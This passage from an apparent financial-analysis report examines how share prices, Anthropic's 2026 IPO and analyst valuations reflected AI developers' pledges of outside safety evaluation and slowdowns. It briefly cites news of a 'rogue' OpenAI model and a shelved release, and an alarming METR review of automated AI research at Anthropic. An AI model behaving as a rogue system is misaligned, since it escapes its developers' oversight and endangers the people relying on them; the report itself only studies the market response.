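Reports from that Monday morning are a poor guide to how shares moved over the full day. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reported Meta down more than 1.4% in early trading. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, published at 11:26 New York time, reported Meta up by about the same amount, along with gains for Alphabet and Microsoft. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 1.7% early but only 0.8% at the close, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*.

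The table gives closing figures, except for the equipment and power suppliers. Most of the figures come from The Standard and Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

| Group | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Chip index −5.9%; Nvidia −3.4%; Micron down over 5%; AMD and Broadcom down over 4% |
| Chip equipment and power suppliers (early trading only) | Lam Research −8%; Applied Materials −7%; Bloom Energy −8.9%; GE Vernova −7.6% |
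| Large cloud companies and Meta | Sector containing Alphabet and Meta +2.8%; no usable closing price for Microsoft or Amazon |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | −2% |
| Cybersecurity companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta up, by unreported amounts |
| Other software companies | Autodesk +7.8%; Intuit +5.5%; Adobe +5.3% |

The equipment and power suppliers probably stayed well down, since the chip index closed almost exactly where it had been in early trading. The figure for Alphabet and Meta is the 2.8% gain for the communication services sector reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The two companies make up more than half of that sector, so it could hardly have risen that much if both had fallen. Microsoft is in the technology sector, which fell 1.7%, but so is Nvidia, so the sector's fall doesn't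 show how Microsoft's shares moved.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that cloud companies might gain from a slowdown. If AI stops improving so fast, they can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have. Nvidia would lose orders as a result. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that Meta could use the extra time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

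The share price moves fit the call for a slowdown in Amodei's essay and have no obvious connection with its promise of outside evaluation. The gains in software are the best clue to this. Investors had been selling companies such as Adobe for fear that AI would take their customers, and slower progress in AI would reduce that threat in a way that an outside evaluator working inside Anthropic would not. Chip equipment makers would lose business if developers built fewer data centres, but outside scrutiny of what happens in those data centres would not reduce their sales.

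### Other news that weekend

The slowdown does not explain all of the losses either. In an interview published the same Saturday, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn part of its stake into cash, which is a good reason for its shares to fall even without talk of a slowdown. We cannot tell from SoftBank's share price alone how much of the 10.7% loss came from each piece of news.

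Investors were also worried about interest rates. The US Federal Reserve was due to set them two days later, and traders put the chance of an increase at about 90%. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which affects what companies pay to borrow, briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023. Oil closed at $105.68 a barrel after attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure. An event study removes these influences only if AI shares respond to them in the usual proportion. AI shares may have responded more strongly than usual, because AI companies had been borrowing heavily to build data centres.

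But more S&P 500 shares rose than fell that day, and trading volume was only about 3% above its recent average. Investors were moving money out of particular companies rather than out of the market as a whole.

SpaceX comes closest to being a listed frontier developer that had just endorsed Amodei's essay. Its shares had traded only since June, too short a time to estimate beta well. Setting alpha to zero and beta to one, the fallback MacKinlay describes for such cases, gives an abnormal return of −1.5%. But Musk had only agreed with Amodei and had not yet promised to admit any evaluators, so a testing pledge cannot have caused the loss.

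Nvidia's loss cannot show how much competitive advantage developers give up by pledging outside testing either. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so if outside testing led Anthropic to lose customers to OpenAI, Nvidia might sell as many chips as before. An event study can measure how the news affected Nvidia, but not how it affected the companies whose competitive advantage was at stake, because they had no share price.

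### The following weeks

The market recovered fairly quickly. On the afternoon of 25 September Nvidia traded at $224.08, about 6% above its close on the 14th and slightly above its price before the essay. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq 100, reached a record on 6 October. The record was about 27,600, or 5% above the index's level on 14 September, according to figures in National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*.

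Share prices may have recovered because investors decided that no slowdown was coming. Luria had pointed out on the 14th that no developer had announced a halt to training, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 eight days later. But so much else happened in those three weeks that the recovery, like the fall, is a poor measure of the pledges' effect.

### Looking for cleaner tests

A better test would be an announcement about outside evaluation on a day when nobody mentioned slowing down. Four later announcements look promising, but there is little usable price evidence for any of them.

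| Date | Announcement | Listed companies that might react | Price evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September | Anthropic chooses Accenture as an evaluator | Accenture | No usable price found |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | SoftBank | US market fell, for several reasons; no usable price found for SoftBank |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | No usable price found |
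| 15 October | METR gets employee-level access to Anthropic | Alphabet and Amazon, as investors in Anthropic | No usable price found |

Any change in Accenture's share price would have reflected what the work was worth to Accenture as the evaluator, not what it cost Anthropic. The shares might barely have moved, because Accenture's commitment to evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, which is small for a company with tens of billions in annual revenue.

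The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly different case, because OpenAI acted on its own tests rather than an outsider's. SoftBank's share price in Tokyo the next morning would still have been a useful estimate of what giving up a launch costs a developer. The American market's fall that day is of little use for this, because Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, blamed it on the war with Iran as well as on news of a rogue OpenAI model.

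The White House Accord offers the best comparison. Four of its six signatories had listed shares or a listed parent, while Microsoft and Amazon had not signed. A researcher could calculate abnormal returns for both groups and subtract one from the other, which would cancel out news that affected all AI companies alike. The difference would still be hard to interpret, since investors might have thought the Accord made stricter laws less likely, which would help Microsoft too.

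METR's arrival at Anthropic is the best case for isolating the effect of outside testing, because Anthropic did not slow anything down at the same time. But Anthropic was still private, and its listed investors are so large that their share prices are not much use for measuring the effect. Suppose a cloud company worth $4 trillion owns 10% of Anthropic, and Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. If METR's presence lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the cloud company would lose $1.5 billion, or about 0.04% of its own value, which is far less than its share price moves on an ordinary day.

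Even with better price data, the effect may be too small to detect. On the earlier assumptions, repeated two-week delays would cost a developer only about 0.7% of its valuation. If its shares moved randomly by 1.5% a day, researchers would need about 36 separate announcements for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, and there aren't that many frontier developers. An event study could more easily detect a large loss, such as one caused by many customers leaving for a rival that launched first.

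### Anthropic's valuation before its listing

Before Anthropic's shares began trading, the closest substitute for a market price was the amount large investors said they might pay. Their estimates fell, according to The Paypers (2026). In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. After 5 November they discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion.

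METR's access became public on 15 October, in the middle of this decline, but the news is unlikely to have been an important cause. The buyers had just seen new financial information, and investors were losing confidence in AI spending generally. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq end sharply lower* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6% on 22 October after Meta reported its first cash outflow in more than a decade. On 30 October the index fell another 2.9%, and Intel lost 28.6% in a day. National Herald also cites a Financial Times report that the investment firm Blackstone had warned investors Anthropic might not get an investment-grade rating at first, which would make its borrowing more expensive.

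On 5 November, METR published the review of automated research at Anthropic that alarmed many people. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% that day, and buyers then cut their estimates of Anthropic's value by about $200 billion. The timing was a coincidence, so it isn't evidence that outside evaluation cost Anthropic $200 billion.

Market reports give a different explanation. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, connects the fall to the midterm elections two days earlier, when voters rejected data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites an estimate by UBS analysts that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. The worst losses were among chipmakers and smaller data-centre operators, as one would expect if investors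 feared that fewer data centres would be built. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12% during the day, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

The Nasdaq 100 fell eight times as much on 5 November as on 14 September. Investors evidently found the politics and financing of data centres more alarming than Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Part of the decline in Anthropic's valuation reflected a falling market. From early October to 19 November, the Nasdaq lost more than 11%. If Anthropic's value moved about twice as much as the index, the market decline would have cut it by about 22%. Its estimated value fell 37%, from $2 trillion to about $1.25 trillion, although $2 trillion was the top of the early estimates and probably exaggerates the fall. The rest of the decline could reflect what buyers learned about its finances and, in principle, concern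 about its pledges, but the estimates don't show how much each contributed.

### The offer and the first day

Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it charge $83 and sell more shares than planned, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and reached $115 before closing at $97.17, which was 17% above the $83 offer price but 13% below the opening price.

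News reports put Anthropic's value that week at anything from $1.3 trillion to more than $2 trillion, because the share price was moving and there are two ways to count shares. Outstanding shares are those that already exist. The fully diluted count adds shares that the company has promised, mostly to employees, but not yet issued. The closing values in The Paypers imply about 13.4 billion outstanding shares and 18.5 billion fully diluted ones, which give the following values.

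| Price | Outstanding shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| $97.17 (first-day close) | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The headline figure in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) is a fully diluted value at the opening price. Comparing it with the $1.3 trillion value of outstanding shares at the close would wrongly suggest a collapse in value.

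It is also unclear whether the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that buyers discussed in early November referred to the fully diluted value or only to outstanding shares. The fully diluted value is more likely, because the original price range of $70 to $78 works out at about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion fully diluted and only about $1 trillion on outstanding shares. On that basis the offer price was a clear improvement, although it was slightly below the buyers' range if they meant outstanding shares.

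A first-day price may not last. SpaceX sold its shares for $135 each in June. They rose above $200, fell to about $108, and were back near $135 when Anthropic listed.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. This should have been the best test of how investors respond, because a listed frontier developer was slowing down alone. However, no usable share price was found for any day between 20 November and 4 December, so the market's response to the delay is unknown.

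Even with those prices, the test would have been difficult. Anthropic's shares had closed only six times before the announcement, so researchers would have had to use the same fallback as for SpaceX. Investors also had some warning, because Amodei had promised at the ceremony that opened trading on 19 November that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. The price change on 30 November should therefore have reflected only the part of the news that investors had not expected.

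In the rough calculation based on Gan's model, a developer that falls six weeks behind loses about 3% of its value. A drop of that size would be noticeable in the share price of a large, established company, but much harder to recognise in a share that had fallen 13% between its first trade and its first close.

### What investors accepted when they bought Anthropic

Anthropic had described its structure and its attitude to safety at length before it sold any shares, and METR was already working inside the company. Investors still wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Altimeter Capital, an early investor, asked for $5 billion of shares, its largest request in 20 years. The pledges evidently did not deter these buyers.

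The price of a share in Anthropic doesn't show how much investors value its testing pledges, because the share also reflects everything else the company has and does, including its models, contracts, debts and founders. An investor who pays $97.17 may think the business would be worth $100 a share without the pledges and that they lower its value by $2.83, or that it would be worth $95 and they add $2.17. To tell which, researchers would need a nearly identical company without the pledges, or a change in the pledges while the shares were trading.

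OpenAI is not similar enough to Anthropic to serve as that comparison. It was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, or 25 times the $50 billion in annualised revenue it had reported to investors. Anthropic's fully diluted value at the first-day close was about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. These similar multiples don't show whether investors paid extra for Anthropic's stronger testing pledge or demanded a discount for it, because the two companies are growing at different speeds, OpenAI has a testing pledge of its own, and OpenAI's valuation comes from a private negotiation.

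Many buyers had reasons unrelated to safety. Intropic, a firm that analyses index funds, expected such funds to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, whether or not the company hosts outside evaluators. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX, quoted in Khaleej Times, said some of the demand might also have come from investors afraid of missing a rare opportunity. The seven companies in the private sale included three with commercial reasons to want Anthropic well funded: Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Google and Microsoft, to which Anthropic owes billions for computing power.

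The 17% gain on the first day doesn't show that investors favored the pledges either. First-day gains are common because banks often price new shares a little low to make sure they sell. Crediting the gain to Amodei's promise at the opening ceremony would also mean blaming the promise for the 13% fall during the rest of the day.

The sale makes the most pessimistic view of the pledges hard to believe. If investors had expected the pledges to destroy half of Anthropic's value, they must have thought the company would be worth about $2.6 trillion without them, based on its outstanding shares. Few of the buyers who had been discussing half that amount two weeks earlier can have believed that. The price they paid is consistent with the pledges lowering or raising Anthropic's value by a few per cent.

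## What investors and analysts say and how they vote

Investors' comments might show how they value a testing pledge more clearly than share prices do, but most of these comments are about a slowdown or regulation, not outside testing.

### Debt, rivals and motives

Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss online bank Swissquote, said in September that a slowdown could hurt lenders as well as shareholders. AI companies have borrowed heavily and signed long contracts for data centres and electricity. If AI spending slows, "the leases, debt and power commitments remain", she told Reuters for the report in The Straits Times. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank added that AI share prices assume a relentless pace of progress, so even a possible delay can lead investors to sell. Both banks earn money when customers trade, whether prices rise or fall, so neither analyst had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

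Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, treats Anthropic's computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. Debt on that scale is a much better reason to avoid a long slowdown than to avoid outside testing.

Other commentators doubted that a slowdown would happen. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead, though Anthropic stepped back eleven weeks later. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley forecast that AI spending would pass $1.2 trillion by 2027. Morgan Stanley later became one of the two lead banks in Anthropic's share sale, so it had a commercial interest in optimism about AI.

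Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, called the developers' warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, from about 147% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. But 47% in three months is still fast, so the company had little reason to hide the slowdown. Burry would also gain from falling prices if he had bet against AI shares at the time.

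Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson suspected a different motive. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage and shape regulation, and that "if they can do that, they can prevent competition". His argument applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to AI. Luria's firm sells research and financial services, and he has no obvious stake in the outcome.

Luria's argument applies to the compulsory testing that Anthropic wants, not to a voluntary pledge, which costs rivals nothing. None of the valuations below counts regulation as protection from competitors. Damodaran expects regulation to reduce Anthropic's profits, and Morningstar, an investment research company, says the market is hard to enter partly because training models is getting more expensive. Investors do not seem to be paying for any benefit from regulation, though they may be overlooking one.

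### The postponement in November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, when it postponed its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value.

Two articles on the German stock-market site Aktiencheck discuss the reasons. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists rumours of strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. The shares also joined widely followed MSCI indices at the close that day, which forced some index funds to buy them. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) mentions a belief that companies that put safety before speed will get on better with regulators, but calls this an interpretation rather than evidence.

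The rise makes it hard to argue that investors were horrified by the delay, though it doesn't show that they liked it. If the delay reduced Anthropic's value by 3%, as the rough calculation from Gan's model suggests, the other news would have had to add about 19%. That is a lot for one day, but the shares had climbed 24% from their 25 November low before Anthropic announced anything.

### How analysts value Anthropic

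Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar comes closest to counting safety as an asset. In *Inside Morningstar's Investment Analysis*, he values Anthropic at $92 a share and gives it a "narrow moat", Morningstar's term for a limited but lasting advantage over competitors. He attributes the moat mainly to the company's expertise, including frontier research, using AI to build better AI, and "safety alignment training". Khan does not value safety training separately. It also differs from outside evaluation, since a company can train its models carefully without letting anyone check them.

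PitchBook, a research company that Morningstar owns, scores AI companies on five measures of quality. In *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), governance makes up 20% of the score, but it refers to the company's legal structure and who controls it. Neither safety testing nor evaluators' access has a score. In June, Anthropic scored 8.0 out of 10 for governance and 8.2 overall. Rolfes thought the governance score could fall to 5.5 once the company published its S-1, which would lower the overall score by half a point.

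Rolfes would be more positive about Anthropic if it became a public benefit corporation cleanly, and less positive if its founders controlled the votes. Public benefit status and founder control both help protect a safety pledge from impatient shareholders. Damodaran also dislikes the founders' power and called the structure "one designed in hell for shareholders". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less. So these protections could raise Anthropic's cost of capital, even if the testing itself costs little.

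The brokers' reasons in the table come from summaries in Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* and Mint's *Anthropic has a path to be the next Apple*. The brokers' full notes may mention risks that the summaries leave out.

| Analyst | Estimate | Main reasons | Safety, governance or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melius | $155 a share within two years | Customers use Claude more as the cost per task falls; Claude runs on several makes of chip | None reported |
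| Citizens | $125 a share | Claude helps to build its own successor | None reported |
| Baird | $125 a share | Business customers, frequent new models, cybersecurity products | Government and security are among investors' fears |
| Morningstar | $92 a share | Wider adoption, better models, ability to charge for them | Safety training is part of an asset |
| Damodaran | $77 a share | Revenue could eventually reach $1 trillion a year | Regulation is a cost; he criticises governance |
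| PitchBook, June | $550 billion to $875 billion for the company | Profit margins and revenue in 2030 | Legal structure affects a separate quality score |

Analysts can sensibly leave outside testing out of their valuations because its effect is small compared with the uncertainty about whether AI will keep improving and how fast businesses will adopt it. On the earlier assumptions, repeated two-week delays would cost a developer about 0.7% of its value, or 64 cents of Morningstar's $92 estimate. Khan's estimates range from $25 in the pessimistic case to $188 in the optimistic one.

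Leaving out accidents is harder to defend. Khan's pessimistic case combines slow adoption, models that stop improving and late data centres. Rolfes's depends on low profit margins. Neither includes a disaster caused by Anthropic's own models, although preventing one is the main purpose of the testing. An analyst who leaves out the expected cost of an accident cannot credit the company for making one less likely.

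Some analysts see advantages in the same things that worry safety researchers. Citizens cited Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, likes that Anthropic keeps some models to itself, because rivals get fewer chances to learn from them. Part of embedded evaluators' job is to examine AI that builds its successors and models that the public has not seen. If Wood is right about the value of secrecy, a leak by evaluators could be expensive for the developer.

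A slowdown would also weaken two reasons for buying the shares. Baird thinks frequent new models are good for the stock, and Citizens expects Claude to speed up research. Outside testing would weaken these reasons only if it delayed the work.

These brokers have interests too. More than 20 banks helped to sell Anthropic's shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic draws bullish Wall Street calls ahead of Nasdaq debut*. Analysts at those banks normally wait several weeks before publishing, in this case until around 14 December, so the firms that published on the first day of trading probably had no part in the sale. They may still hope for work from Anthropic later. Damodaran has said he would consider buying the shares at a discount, so he would benefit from a lower price.

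### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the $83 offer price, the stakes were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion. In its filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as each being an investor, customer, distributor and competitor. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the three companies, which resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a commission.

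Google's stake in Anthropic can conflict with its own AI business. If a delay cost Anthropic 3% of its value, Google would lose about $4.5 billion on its stake. But Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth about $3.5 trillion in mid-November, so it would break even if the delay helped its own AI business enough to raise Alphabet's value by 0.13%. Google therefore might not mind a delay at Anthropic. It would also mind a leak less than other investors would if the secret reached its own engineers, so Anthropic has good reason to be careful about who else its evaluators work for.

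Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they cannot vote on its testing pledges. These become ordinary shares only when the companies sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon could own up to 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its convertible Anthropic debt into shares, but it chose to keep a 12% limit that restricts these conversions. Google has a limit of 14.99%. Neither company can sell quickly in protest, because large holders have to keep their shares for six months to a year.

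Investors can still apply pressure through their contracts. Rolfes warned in June that Anthropic's revenue and shareholder base would both suffer if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment to the company. Microsoft helped bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 through pressure rather than a vote.

Microsoft benefits if either of the two leading developers does well, so it has less reason than most investors to care which of them loses a few weeks to testing. It committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Nolan (2026), and receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Rolfes in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

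Nvidia wants its customers to keep buying chips. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development Rattle* reported that Nvidia was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic when Amodei's essay lowered Nvidia's share price. Nvidia later invested $10 billion when Anthropic listed. That is less than a tenth of Nvidia's abnormal loss of market value on 14 September, and some of the money will probably return to Nvidia as chip orders.

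All seven companies that invested in the $26 billion private sale of Anthropic's shares sell chips or computing power. They have reason to prefer testing to a slowdown, because testing and monitoring use computing power, while a pause in training could reduce demand for it. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that outside evaluation makes Anthropic more valuable to an ordinary shareholder.

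### Shareholder votes and large funds

Shareholders of listed companies can propose that the board report on how it oversees AI, or that it let outsiders check. These votes are usually advisory, but a high result can embarrass a board. Where founders control many votes, the published result understates support among everyone else. If all the founders vote against a proposal,

support among other holders = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes)

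Alphabet's founders have about half the votes, so a proposal that got 20% despite their opposition would have the support of about 40% of the other votes. If Zuckerberg held 60% of the votes at Meta and opposed a proposal, 20% would be half of the other votes. Microsoft's result would not need this adjustment. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders opposed would get only about 30% of all votes even if 60% of the other votes supported it.

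A search found no usable vote counts for proposals on AI oversight at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft in 2025 and 2026, and no statement by a large pension or sovereign fund about embedded evaluation. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable. But GIC first invested in 2025, before the testing pledge existed, and owning shares does not show what a fund thinks of a particular policy.

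### What business customers pay for

Rolfes thinks safety helps Anthropic charge more. In Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios*, he argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to lack the safeguards and safety record that companies want for important work. Khan says in the same article that businesses care about the cost of a completed task, and that cheap models often need several attempts. Both explanations could be true, but if Khan's matters more, customers will pay for outside evaluation only when it helps them predict which model will do the job properly.

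Rolfes also expects failures by AI agents to cost developers money through lawsuits, tighter rules, security spending and lost trust. He advises investors to check whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. He therefore treats safety as both a financial benefit and a cost, which is more realistic than treating it purely as a cost or a selling point, but he doesn't estimate the net effect.

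Anthropic's sales show at least that customers did not leave in large numbers after METR started work there. Annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, before METR published its alarming review, and the brokerage GF Securities expected it to be about $89 billion in December, after the review. Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so customers who lost confidence could have cut their spending quickly. But the December figure is a forecast, and revenue was growing much faster before the pledge.

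Customers may also be slow to respond to a delay or an audit. Rolfes estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that customers find it hard to replace a model built into their software and compliance procedures. A two-week delay to a new model is therefore unlikely to make them leave. By the same reasoning, a rival's customers are unlikely to switch to Anthropic just because METR has a desk there.

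Contracts would provide better evidence of whether outside evaluation wins business. A hospital could give bidders extra points for an independent evaluation, or an insurer could quote businesses different premiums depending on whether they use an evaluated model. Research for this report found no tender, customer survey or insurance price that isolates the value of outside evaluation, so the claim that it wins business still rests on what analysts and developers say.
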